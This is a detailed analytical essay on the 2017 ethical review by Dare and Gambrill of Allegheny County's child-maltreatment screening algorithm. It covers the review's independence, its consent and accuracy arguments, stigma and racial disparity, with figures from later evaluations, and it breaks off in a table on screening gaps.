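# Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill's ethical review of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

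## The screening tool, the reviewers and their link to its developers

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses existing records to estimate the chance of a future event. Since August 2016, child protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used it to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Before the launch, the philosopher Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the plan. In *Ethical Analysis*, Dare and Gambrill (2017) judged the tool "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations, and added that not using the most accurate predictor raised ethical problems. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS),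 which commissioned and runs the tool, presents their verdict as the finding of an independent review.

### What a hotline screener decides

Reports to the hotline, called referrals, reach the county through the state's ChildLine or the county's own number. State law sorts them into two classes. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect come under the "child protective services" statute, and an investigation must begin within 24 hours, whatever the screener thinks. Other allegations come under "general protective services", and the county decides whether to investigate them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, give neglect, truancy and substance use by parents as typical examples, and put this class at 79 percent of referrals in 2017.

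The screener and a supervisor can screen out a discretionary referral, which closes it without an investigation, or screen it in, which opens an investigation. They can also order a field screen, a visit to check on the child, before they choose. Staff screened out 52 percent of the 116,436 discretionary referrals between April 2010 and May 2016, according to the developers' methodology report, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, which DHS published in 2017.

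DHS links records from child protection, mental health, drug and alcohol treatment, homeless services and other agencies, and screeners could already look up everyone named in a call. But reading all the records took time, and nothing ensured that two screeners would weigh them alike. A screener might consider a father's recent criminal record in one child's case, while in another case nobody read it. The AFST was meant to process and weigh the records in the same way for every case.

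### How the first version worked

Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology (AUT), led the team that built the model. Ideally the team would have predicted serious harm itself, but deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare in one county to model. Nor did discretionary referrals carry a meaningful official finding of whether maltreatment had occurred. The team therefore chose two substitutes, each tied to one of the screener's options:

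- the chance that a child enters foster care within two years if staff screen the referral in (placement)
- the chance that someone reports the child again within two years if staff screen the referral out (re-referral)

The developers fitted a regression model for each outcome to 76,964 past records, each covering one child in one referral. They started with more than 800 variables and kept 112. The original variables included earlier referrals, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare receipt, behavioral health treatment and neighborhood poverty. They described the alleged victim, the other children, the parents and the alleged perpetrator.

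When a new referral came in, the software ran both models for every child named in it, whether or not the caller had described that child as a victim. It converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, so a placement score of 20 put a child in the top 5 percent of predicted risk. Staff saw only the highest score for the whole referral, so if one child's highest score was 12 and a sibling's was 16, the screen showed 16.

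The highest placement scores also triggered a label, "mandatory screen-in". The developers set its threshold to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. In past data, the label would have covered 24 percent of all referrals and 49 percent of those involving such deaths or near-deaths. Staff had screened out a quarter of the referrals that would have been labeled. A supervisor could still override the label, and DHS documented and reviewed the overrides. According to DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), staff screened in 61 percent of labeled referrals over the life of the tool's first version. Investigators and courts did not see the score. About a tenth of referrals got no score because the county had too little information on the people involved.

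Version 2, which predicts only placement, took over in December 2018 and is the latest version named on DHS's analytics page for the tool. The county's current page on the AFST shows it still in use in 2026.

### From the call for proposals to publication

In 2014, DHS requested proposals for better ways to use its linked data. Allegheny County's *Award Details* list the resulting contract as dated September 1, 2014, lasting nine months and worth $500,000. The county and the researchers did not decide until mid-2015 to score children when a call came in to the hotline rather than at birth. The reviewers later gave that choice considerable weight.

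Dare and Gambrill wrote their review in response to two papers by Vaithianathan, Nan Jiang, Tim Maloney and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The first, dated February 6, 2016, covered the use of a predictive model at the county's call center, and the second, dated March 23, covered racial disparities. The reviewers quote the second paper, so they cannot have finished before late March. According to DHS's preface to the 2017 package, they finished before the tool launched in August. Sam Waxman wrote about the review in The Chronicle of Social Change while the county still hoped to launch as early as July. At that point Dare was already describing the main findings, but the review was still due "shortly" and county officials had not read it, which suggests that it was finished in the spring or early summer of 2016. Officials also said that they would send it out for peer review, a step that the preface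 does not list. The county published the review in April 2017, eight months after the launch.

The design was still changing when the review was written, so the published verdict concerns a plan that differed in some respects from the tool screeners received. The review treats "mandated home visits" as one possible response to a high score and never uses the term "mandatory screen-in". It also relies on a rule requiring a field screen for every child under seven who was the subject of a call. When DHS launched the tool, it narrowed that rule, mainly to children aged three and under, but also required field screens for some repeat referrals and for children schooled at home or online.

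### The reviewers' earlier work

Both reviewers had written on risk assessment for years. Gambrill and Aron Shlonsky published "Risk Assessment in Context" in 2000, and the AFST's developers cite it on the harm done when an agency misjudges a family's risk. Gambrill's book *Critical Thinking in Clinical Practice* (2012) is about the quality of professional judgment, which is also a concern in the review's discussion of confirmation bias, staff training and services of unproven value.

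Dare had worked on predictive modeling in New Zealand before he reviewed the Allegheny tool. In 2012 that country's Ministry of Social Development commissioned a study of whether administrative data could identify children at risk of maltreatment. A team based at the University of Auckland built a model, which Vaithianathan (2014) presented at a conference in Melbourne. Dare wrote an ethical review of predictive modeling for the ministry in 2013. He tested the technique against the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, one of which requires that a treatment exist for the condition. Child maltreatment has no treatment in the way that tuberculosis does. Dare argued that the principle rests on the more general idea that a screening program that may do harm must be able to deliver benefits that make up for it. He concluded that there was enough evidence that interventions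 prompted by predictive models could meet this requirement. The 2017 review refers the reader to the 2013 report instead of repeating the analysis, and adds that accurate models "appear to perform well under the principles".

Dare had defended predictive modeling in child protection, in a project close to Vaithianathan's own, before Allegheny County asked for proposals. This does not disqualify him as a reviewer, since few philosophers knew the subject, but a reader of the Pittsburgh review would want to know it and can learn part of it from the reference list.

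### The word "independent"

According to the developers' methodology report of April 2017, the consortium that won the contract in the fall of 2014 consisted of Vaithianathan, Jiang and Maloney at AUT, Putnam-Hornstein at the University of Southern California, Gambrill at Berkeley and Dare at the University of Auckland. On this account, both reviewers belonged to the group whose product they reviewed. The reference list does not indicate this closer connection.

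DHS's preface, a few pages earlier in the same package, has a different list. It names Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein, Maloney and Jiang, adds Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland and Marianne Bitler of the University of California, Irvine, and introduces Dare and Gambrill only as reviewers. The updated package of 2019 reprints both lists without reconciling them. The introduction to the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* copies the preface, but in a later answer the county says the contract went to researchers from AUT, the University of Southern California, Berkeley and the University of Auckland, who "conducted the work". Gambrill worked at Berkeley and nobody on the preface's list did, so this answer supports the developers' version.

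The lists may differ for the innocent reason that the team changed after the award, with Dare and Gambrill stepping back to act as reviewers while de Haan and Bitler joined. The proposal would help to settle this. Beryl Lipton asked DHS for the proposals, the contracts and any papers on ethical review in a public records request titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county sent files in reply, but the request's page on the website MuckRock has a notice of permanent embargo.

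It is also unclear whether or how the reviewers were paid. DHS puts the cost of developing the tool at $1,185,424, divided among AUT, the consulting firm Deloitte and two outside evaluators, and does not list the ethical review separately. The money may have come from AUT's $500,000 or from another budget, or the reviewers may have worked for nothing. The first possibility fits the consortium list best, but the cost table doesn't prove it. By contrast, the two evaluators, Stanford University and the firm Hornby Zeller Associates, won separate contracts after a separate call for proposals, so their separation from the developers is documented.

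The methodology report and DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) nevertheless both describe the ethical review as "independent". Vaithianathan told The Chronicle of Social Change that her team would be "very reluctant" to deploy such models without an independent ethical review. Yet the methodology report also credits Dare and Gambrill with ethical guidelines that "guided the tool development and implementation process". Advisers who then review the result are partly reviewing their own advice. Advising a project from within is still respectable work, and ethicists who join early can change a design while it is easier to change. Having ethicists on the team may also have helped it win the contract. Dennis Culhane (2023), a social policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, listed "concern with ethical issues" among the winning team's merits. The review refers to "the consortium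 of researchers led by Vaithianathan" in the third person and discloses neither membership of the consortium nor payment.

### The criticism of 2018

The public challenge came from the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that opposes needless removal of children from their families. In *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare*, a blog post of March 29, 2018, the group compared Dare to a baseball umpire who helps to coach one of the teams and has written a handbook with its manager. The post's author had served on the committee that recommended Marc Cherna, then the department's director, for the job, and he praised Cherna's record in the same post. Some of his specific complaints are better supported than others.

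The post describes Vaithianathan as Dare's colleague at the University of Auckland. County documents consistently place her at AUT, a different university in the same city, which undermines the suggestion that she and Dare shared a workplace. The mistake is understandable, because the earlier New Zealand model came from a University of Auckland team and The Chronicle of Social Change gave her both affiliations in one article.

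The charge that Dare and Vaithianathan had written papers together does not depend on that mistake. The post gives no titles, but the claim is plausible because both had worked on predictive modeling for the New Zealand ministry. The county's own package contains stronger evidence, which the post does not mention. In it, the developers describe Dare as a member of their team.

NCCPR called the review "startlingly superficial" and said it was nine pages long, with few citations, all of them to the tool's designers or to Dare. The page count is right, but the description of the citations is slightly wrong. Of the six references, two are to Gambrill's work, two are to Dare's and two are to the developers' papers, so every work cited is still by a reviewer or a developer. In the same post, NCCPR also asked why the county had not approached Emily Keddell of the University of Otago, who had written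 less favorably about Vaithianathan's work. It suggested, without offering evidence, that officials feared an unwelcome answer.

Neither DHS nor Dare and Gambrill seem to have answered the complaint about independence. An older county page on the AFST includes the department's replies to other critics and a newspaper letter answering NCCPR's Richard Wexler, but the letter appeared six days before the post. The county still calls the analysis independent on its current page. For a later model, used in its Hello Baby program for families with newborns, DHS chose different reviewers, Michael Veale of University College London and Deborah Daro of the University of Chicago, according to its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020). Neither is on either list of the AFST team.

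A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but it does not refute it. Dare and Gambrill argue that a model's errors matter only in comparison with the errors screeners make without it, and a reader can test that argument without knowing who paid for the review. Readers have to take other claims on trust. The review states without a citation that predictive models are more accurate than any alternative, and it assumes that the tool uses only records that a diligent screener could already have read. Confidence in such claims depends partly on the reviewers' standing, which membership in the winning consortium reduces. The press mostly reported the verdict without the reasoning. NCCPR quotes *The New York Times Magazine* and an opinion piece in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, both of which reported that the reviewers thought it might be, or would be, unethical not to use the tool.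 Readers who knew the review only from such coverage had little basis for judging it except the reviewers' supposed independence from the project. Even those who read all nine pages could check only the objections that Dare and Gambrill chose to raise, and the reference list includes no outside critics.

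## Consent, error and the argument from accuracy

### Scoring families without their consent

The AFST uses the records of people named in a hotline call without asking their permission, and Dare and Gambrill doubt that anyone could design a meaningful way to ask. Agencies collected the records for other purposes, and many people had no real choice about providing them. Nobody can opt out of a criminal record, and parents have to give details to get treatment or benefits. The reviewers therefore look for reasons that could justify scoring a family without consent.

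Dare and Gambrill give three reasons why scoring families after a call is easier to justify than scoring every child at birth. First, a call gives the county at least some reason to inquire, whereas it has none for a newborn whom nobody has reported. Second, the county scores fewer families. Third, if DHS was already entitled to look at the records when a call came in, the tool is just a more effective way of doing something already permitted.

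A call is modest evidence, since some callers are anonymous and, as the developers later noted, custody disputes can produce repeated reports. But a screener must respond to every call, and checking records is less intrusive than visiting the home. Scoring fewer families limits how widely the burden falls but does not justify it for those who bear it. Neither the evidence of a call nor the need to respond to one would apply to a model that scores newborns, such as the county's later Hello Baby model.

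Dare and Gambrill write that the strength of the appeal to existing permission depends on how far the tool delivers information that was available "in principle" to "a diligent call screener". DHS dropped this condition in its response to the review, declaring that consent and privacy were not areas of concern because the tool used only data that screeners could already see.

That answer concerns what goes into the score. The first version's placement model weighted 71 variables, including the share of the past two years that other children in the referral had spent on food stamps. A screener could have looked up each item, but a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process (DHS, *Frequently-Asked Questions*), and reading the full history of everyone named in a call "could take hours" (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision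 making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). Even a diligent screener could not have worked out the weights, which come from what happened to tens of thousands of other children. A child's ranking in the riskiest 5 percent is therefore new information that no record contains. Version 2 also uses records that a screener might be entitled to open but would have little reason to think of. According to its methodology report, it checks birth records for whether the mother smoked before pregnancy and whether Medicaid paid for the delivery.

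The reviewers could reply that a screener also goes beyond what is in the file when judging how much danger a child is in. Making that judgment is the screener's job, and the AFST does it more consistently. This reply is fair, but it is in tension with the rest of the review. The more screeners learn from the tool that they could not have worked out themselves, the stronger the argument from accuracy becomes, but the weaker the appeal to existing permission. The two arguments are compatible only if the county needed no new permission to read the records but does need a separate justification for what it infers from them. That justification has to come from the benefit to children, so the consent argument depends on the argument from accuracy.

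### Records of relatives

The score also uses data about people whom the caller may have mentioned only in passing. The first version counted behavioral health events for everyone named in the referral, with separate counts for neurotic disorders and for drugs and alcohol. If a grandmother in the home had once sought treatment for a neurotic disorder, that could change the score.

Dare and Gambrill apply the same reasoning to relatives, and add that the county should have protocols for using their information. They also state their assumption that the model creates no new rights of access. The call is a weaker justification for using relatives' records. It is a reason to ask whether the child is safe, and the adults in the home clearly affect the answer, but it is not evidence against the grandmother. The best defense is that the tool uses her record to assess the child's situation and shows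 the screener only a number. That defense would be stronger if the number replaced reading her file, but screeners can still open it. In its response, DHS cited its existing rights over the data and its compliance with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but described no protocol for relatives.

### The comparative argument

The main argument of the review has five steps:

1. Screeners already decide which referrals to investigate, and will go on deciding with or without the tool.
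2. Every way of deciding produces false positives and false negatives.
3. A predictive risk model produces fewer of them than any alternative, and its errors are easier to measure.
4. Fewer errors mean fewer families stigmatized for nothing and fewer children left unprotected.
5. There are therefore significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate model.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they answer the common complaint that the AFST will flag harmless families. Screeners without the tool also send investigators to harmless families, so to give a reason to reject it, a critic has to show that it makes matters worse than some realistic alternative. But old practice is not the only alternative, and the reviewers never consider spending the same money on extra screeners or more time per call.

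Dare and Gambrill's argument depends mostly on the claim that a model makes fewer errors than both manual risk assessment tools and "very good child protection professionals", but they cite no study to support it. They could have cited research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical models generally predicted better than experts. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include two of the AFST's developers, point to this research. It is a good reason to expect a model to do well, but it does not establish that the AFST predicts better than Allegheny County's screeners.

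Better predictions also may not lead to better decisions, because a person sees the score and then decides. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that earlier research often found that people with a decision aid did no better than people without one. The first version of the AFST did not use the allegation itself, so it could miss an emergency that the caller had just described. Screeners and the score can make up for each other's gaps. After the launch, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This supports leaving the final decision to staff more than it supports the claim that the model makes fewer errors than they do.

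The reviewers use "transparency" to mean that outsiders can measure how often a model is wrong, which is much harder to do with a screener's judgment. The AFST supports their point, because its developers rechecked their own method and found that the first accuracy figures they had published were too high.

### How accurate the first version was

The developers' 2017 methodology report gives an AUC of 0.76 for the placement model without race, which the county adopted. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model would rank the first child higher about 76 times in 100. The developers tested the model on a random 30 percent of the records, which they did not use to estimate the weights. But this split put siblings from the same call in both the training and test records. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the training records in effect already contained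 some of the test outcomes. The developers had also chosen the variables using all the records, including the test records.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the test without the overlap. They got 0.74 for a copy of the AFST and 0.70 for a regression using every available variable. DHS now reports 0.70 and cites their paper, so it may have taken the number for the wrong model and understated the tool's accuracy. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, gives 0.72 for Allegheny and attributes it to an internal DHS report. By any of these figures, the tool is much better than guessing but still often wrong. All the corrected tests used only referrals that staff had screened in, because without an investigation nobody can observe whether one would have led to placement.

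An AUC does not show whether the tool is better than the alternatives. The developers compared it with Structured Decision Making (SDM), a risk assessment that caseworkers fill in by hand. They divided Allegheny children into risk groups of the same relative size as those in a published study of SDM in California. Placement was 23 times as common in the top 7 percent as in the lowest group in Allegheny, compared with 9 times in California. The populations differ too much for these ratios to show which tool is better. The California families had all been investigated, their follow-up lasted 18 months instead of two years, and placement was about half as common overall. The Allegheny figures also came from the flawed test.

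A fairer comparison came later, when researchers in California compared SDM with a model closely based on the Allegheny work. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked highest, 75 percent entered foster care, compared with 50 percent of an equally large group ranked highest by SDM, according to DHS's 2024 research summary. The model's group also had more substantiated abuse, 33 percent compared with 13 percent. The reviewers' claim therefore holds up fairly well against manual tools, though on evidence that did not exist when they made it. But Allegheny County had used no such tool before 2016, so the AFST did not replace one.

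The tool supplemented the judgment of screeners, who had screened out a quarter of the referrals it would have labeled. DHS relies on this figure, but those decisions were errors only if the score was right about the families. DHS adds that nine in ten of the highest-scoring children whom staff screened out were reported again within two years, and that half of those screened in entered foster care. These figures suggest that screeners were missing something, although a new report is not proof of harm. DHS also says that staff screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, while the methodology report gives 24 percent for its low-risk group, and DHS does not explain the difference.

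The Stanford evaluation came closest to testing the decisions themselves. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. After the launch, decisions to screen in became more accurate. Decisions to screen out did not, and for children aged four to six they became slightly less accurate, possibly because the county had stopped requiring field screens for most of that age group. These results give the reviewers some support, but much less than their wording suggests. In January 2026, the AFST's lead developer still described evidence on the practical effects of such tools as "limited" in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, a paper by Haim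 and Vaithianathan.

### What the label does to 1,000 referrals

The methodology report also tabulates outcomes for each risk group, so readers can count errors. The table below applies the report's percentages to 1,000 referrals.

| | Placement within two years | No placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | 54 | 186 | 240 |
| No such label | 43 | 717 | 760 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

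The label catches a little over half of the placements, and more than three-quarters of the referrals that get it do not end in placement. Labeling 240 referrals at random would have caught about 23 placements instead of 54. (Adding up the lower risk groups one by one gives about 40 missed placements instead of 43, because the published percentages are rounded.)

The table covers the whole sample, including the records that the developers used to build the model, which makes the model look more accurate. Past screening decisions also affect the outcomes. An investigation can lead to a placement that would not otherwise have happened. Help that follows an investigation can also prevent a placement, and a correct warning then appears in the table as a false positive. Some of the 186 families may also have had problems that justified a visit.

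The same report allows a rough comparison between the model and staff. Staff screened in about half of all children, and 13 percent of those children entered foster care within two years, against 5 percent of those screened out. About 72 percent of placements were therefore among the children staff chose to investigate. The labeled referrals and the next risk group down make up 51 percent of the total and contain about 80 percent of placements, so the model does slightly better. Both figures are inflated, the staff's because investigations led to some of the placements, and the model's because it was tested partly on the data used to build it.

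### Objections to using the most accurate instrument

Dare and Gambrill conclude that an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument is "hard to conceive", but several exist, and the tool's own developers took one of them seriously.

The AFST can predict placement accurately and still misjudge the risk of serious harm, because it uses placement as a substitute for harm, and placement is an official decision. In some cases a caseworker's opinion of risk may explain most of the variation in removals, according to research cited in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. If officials remove some children needlessly, a perfect forecast of placement will include those children. Chouldechova and colleagues propose an "oracle test" for such worries, which asks which objections would remain if an oracle always knew which children would enter foster care. The objection to using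 placement as a substitute for harm would remain.

DHS replies that a judge decides on placement, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, and that hotline staff have no part in it. The scores are also related to injuries. Children whose highest score was 20 had hospital visits for physical assault at 17 times the rate of children whose highest score was 1, while for accidental falls the ratio was only 1.4. But the developers included visits that came before the referral, so an assault might have prompted the call. For version 2 they also counted later visits separately, and the odds of a visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk referral as after any other. A smaller ratio is expected because this test did not compare only the highest and lowest scores. As a check they looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and reported no strong link. Yet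 among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. The score probably does reflect real danger, but it may also reflect something more general, such as how often a family uses the hospital.

A second objection is that the two kinds of error are not equally bad. The reviewers ask how the county can make "the fewest errors". In the example above, the label produces 229 errors (186 false positives and 43 false negatives), while labeling nobody would produce only 97. If the only aim were to minimize the number of errors, the county should not use the label at all. The label is worth using only if missing a child who will enter foster care is at least about three and a half times as bad as wrongly labeling a family. Many people would accept that ratio, but it is a moral judgment that cannot be derived from measures of accuracy.

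The best reply is that a model which ranks families better lets the county do better whatever ratio it chooses. The objection then concerns where to set the threshold, and the reviewers acknowledge that a higher threshold has its own drawbacks. This reply works if the better model is better at the threshold actually in use, which a higher AUC does not guarantee. It also assumes that the best available model is good enough for the task. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Mismatches* that before developers build anything, they should compare the performance a task requires with what they can realistically achieve. They mention predicting child maltreatment as a case where the serious harm from errors led critics to favor lower-stakes preventive systems. Dare and Gambrill would answer that screeners have to decide about each call anyway. That is true of the decision to investigate,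 but the county could have used the same predictions only to offer voluntary help.

The developers faced the third objection, that the most accurate model may be hard to explain, in early 2017 when they tried a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. It had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.77 for the regression. When each model flagged a quarter of referrals, the random forest identified 77 percent of placements and the regression 58 percent. The reviewers' principle implied that the county should switch at once. The developers hesitated because they could not clearly explain why one person scored higher than another, and they recommended keeping the regression score and adding the random forest as a separate flag.

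Most of the random forest's advantage disappeared in the corrected test, where it scored 0.77 and the copy of the AFST scored 0.74. For version 2 the gap was smaller still, 0.763 against 0.760 for LASSO, a form of regression that discards weak variables. The county chose LASSO, partly because it was easier to maintain and check. Dare and Gambrill could reply that a model nobody can debug will not stay accurate for long, and the wrong scores after the launch give that reply some support. But it does not explain why the county left race out of the first version, even though including it made the predictions very slightly more accurate.

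## Stigma and racial disparity in the records

The county left race out of the first version of the tool because of concerns about racial bias. Dare and Gambrill discuss racial bias as part of the wider problems of wrong predictions and stigma.

### Labels and existing disapproval

Dare and Gambrill acknowledge that a "high risk" label can harm a family even if no maltreatment ever occurs. Other people often misunderstand the label, and their reactions may make maltreatment more likely. The harm also tends to fall on people who already face social disapproval.

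Dare and Gambrill reply, as they did about errors, that the problem existed before the tool. Child protection staff already drew negative conclusions from the link between poverty and maltreatment and intruded on harmless families. A score might help staff resist their first impressions and choose more carefully whom to visit. They also want the county to restrict access to the score and to teach staff that a high-risk parent is not yet a perpetrator.

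Restricting access to the score limits one kind of stigma, since neighbors and teachers who never learn it can't hold it against the family. But they may notice an investigation, which a high score makes more likely. As with errors, the alternatives to this tool include a less stigmatizing model the county could have built, as well as its old practice.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2023, suggests that removing variables that permanently mark people would have made the model only slightly less accurate. The auditors studied the form of version 2 in use in 2021, using the model's weights and records from 2010 to 2014. Several variables recorded whether a person had ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. A jail booking counted even if no conviction followed, and nothing the person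 did later could remove it. The jail variable applied to 65 percent of referrals involving Black households and 40 percent of the others. When the auditors retrained the model without the "ever" variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

The gain for families would have been modest too. Among referrals naming five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households. Removing the "ever" variables narrowed the gap from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. The remaining variables evidently contained much of the same information.

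The audit also covers disability, which Dare and Gambrill do not mention. The model included whether the alleged victim or alleged perpetrator had any history in the county's behavioral health records, and how recently a parent had used those services. Among people whose records were otherwise identical, the auditors found that those whose alleged perpetrator had such a history scored up to three points higher. Families who pay for private treatment probably leave no such record. A defender of the tool could answer that a parent's mental illness sometimes affects a child's safety, and that a careful screener would consider it too. But a variable for any history at all treats someone who recovered years ago like someone who is ill now.

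### The comparison with stop and search

The developers told the reviewers that Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. After a referral, Black children were also more likely to be investigated and placed in foster care. A model fitted to these records will tend to rate Black children as higher risk.

Dare and Gambrill think that whether the racial disparity is wrong depends on its cause. If Black children need protection more often, perhaps because their families are poorer, the scores may reflect that need. If the people who report and investigate families are biased, the scores will repeat that bias and may reinforce it. Dare and Gambrill don't choose between these explanations, although they note in a footnote that poverty does not seem to account for the whole disparity.

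Later research supports both explanations. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite several studies in which the disparities shrank or reversed after researchers controlled for income. They also cite a Michigan study that compared calls about children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care, and call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that disparity.

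Dare and Gambrill compare the AFST with predictive policing. Officers stop and search young Black men more often than young white men, so they find more drugs on them, and they more often arrest them where a white man would get a warning. A model trained on these arrests rates young Black men as more likely to offend, so police return to them. The reviewers accept that past contact with child protection could inflate a family's score in a similar way. They argue that the consequences differ, because a high score leads to a visit meant to assess the actual risk and reduce it. They conclude that the objection to using biased data in "punitive contexts" does not apply to the AFST.

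This contrast between police searches and child welfare investigations is weak where it relies on investigations finding the true risk. A search also establishes a fact, whether the man is carrying drugs, and if he isn't, he can go. The objection to searches is that officers search Black men more often and therefore record more of their offenses. Investigations can have the same effect. If caseworkers visit more Black homes, they will record more problems there, while similar problems in unvisited white homes stay out of the data.

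These records affect later scores. According to the methodology report published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the first version's variables included a child's recent referrals, earlier referrals with validated findings and recent placements. Even if an investigation finds nothing, the call that prompted it still counts as a referral. A visit can also disprove part of a report and still raise concerns. In a 2022 blog post for the research lab GroupLens, a researcher describes sitting beside a social worker who was handling a report of a filthy house and parents on cocaine. Someone had gone to check and found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year, and a father who had a job but said he was using drugs again.

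The reviewers' best evidence that a closer look corrects bias comes from field screens. When the rules required a field screen, for children under seven, screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children. For older children, when the rules didn't require one, they were more inclined to screen in Black children than white children. But a field screen comes before the decision to investigate, and the tool's label for the highest scores calls for a full investigation. Dare and Gambrill also cite this finding as an example of the transparency of predictive models, although it concerns decisions screeners made before the tool existed.

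### Whether an investigation helps

The claim that an investigation is supportive matters more to the contrast, and the developers were less sure of it than the reviewers. In their methodology report, the developers warn of "potentially deleterious effects on families" and say that, other things being equal, society should want fewer investigations. An investigation may lead to useful services, but also to compulsory ones or the removal of a child. Saxena, Moon and colleagues studied notes from an agency in the Midwest in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). They concluded that the system itself puts families at risk, because caseworkers watch parents too closely and parents have little say in decisions.

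*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) provides better evidence on the effects of investigations in Allegheny County. It compares children just above and just below the score at which the tool defaults to an investigation. These two groups should be much alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the investigation. In the two months after the referral, children just above the score had fewer injuries and more preventive care, whatever their race. The benefit seemed to come from the investigation itself and not from removal.

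This finding is the strongest evidence for the reviewers' view, though it covers a short period and only families near the threshold. The same study found that investigations made parents more likely to go to jail, which punishes the parent even if it protects the child. In the version of the tool that the ACLU audited, a stay in the county jail also became a permanent part of the record used to score the family.

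The best defense of the contrast with policing is that the AFST scores a child, who may benefit from the visit, while a policing model scores the person officers will search. If the county lowered Black children's scores to offset bias, it might leave some of them in danger. Dare and Gambrill similarly warn against responses to disparity that neglect children who could be helped. Investigating more Black families could therefore protect more Black children but also place a heavier burden on Black parents. The defense works only if investigations do more good than harm on average, and even then it doesn't justify subjecting Black families to more of the mistaken investigations.

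### Race as a predictor

According to the methodology report, the county decided after the ethical review that the model could use race if this substantially improved its accuracy. The report adds that the review addresses the matter "more fully", but the published review hardly addresses it. Dare and Gambrill mention that cases like stop and search might suggest that a tool should ignore race, and argue that the AFST is different. They never say whether the county may use race as a predictor. The developers may have been thinking of other advice from the reviewers, but the county's package does not include any.

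The developers tested the model both ways:

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for placement | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AUC for re-referral | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Deaths and near-deaths covered by the mandatory screen-in label | 49% | 49% |
| Black children's share of labeled cases | 56% | 51% |
| Black children's share of low-risk cases | 15% | 19% |

They recommended leaving race out because the models with and without it covered the same share of deaths and near-deaths. The county followed this advice, giving up a little accuracy to reduce a racial disparity.

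Leaving race out of the model reduced only part of the disparity. Black children made up 37 percent of all cases, so the model without race would have labeled about 33 percent of Black children and 19 percent of other children. With race included, the figures would have been about 36 and 17 percent if the model labeled the same number of cases. The developers warned that other variables, such as criminal history, still carried information about race, and they called for continued monitoring. The model without race also ranked Black children less accurately than other children, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.81.

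### Scores, decisions and removals

Later studies seem to disagree about whether the AFST makes racial disparity worse because they measure different things. The ACLU examined the scores and calculated that, under a recent rule for the highest scores, the tool would label 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households high risk. Scores for individual children were distributed much more evenly. The gap widened for households because the tool gives each household the score of its highest-scoring child, and the gap remained when the ACLU compared households with the same number of children. Dare and Gambrill describe this household scoring rule in their summary of the tool but do not discuss its effect on disparity.

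Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked in 2022 what would have happened if the county had followed the scores. According to a news report on the Pulitzer Center's website, the tool acting alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. Screeners narrowed that gap by overriding some of the scores. The ACLU puts the reduction at 11 percent, apparently meaning percentage points, and says some screeners disregarded high scores they thought mainly reflected poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is true, but the study still shows how much the result depends on the people who can overrule the score.

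Judging whether the tool made things better or worse requires comparing decisions before and after its launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did this in the 2019 Stanford evaluation, which covered about 31,000 children before the launch and 34,000 after. According to the blog Child Welfare Monitor, they found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial or ethnic groups. This is evidence against the fear that the tool would greatly increase disparity, but the evaluation followed cases for only 17 months and could easily have missed a smaller effect.

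Rittenhouse and colleagues had more data, 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and compared these referrals with those involving white children and no Black children. The table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| Outcome | Gap before the launch | Reduction after the launch |
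|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all referrals | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| Screened in, similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | 3.1 |
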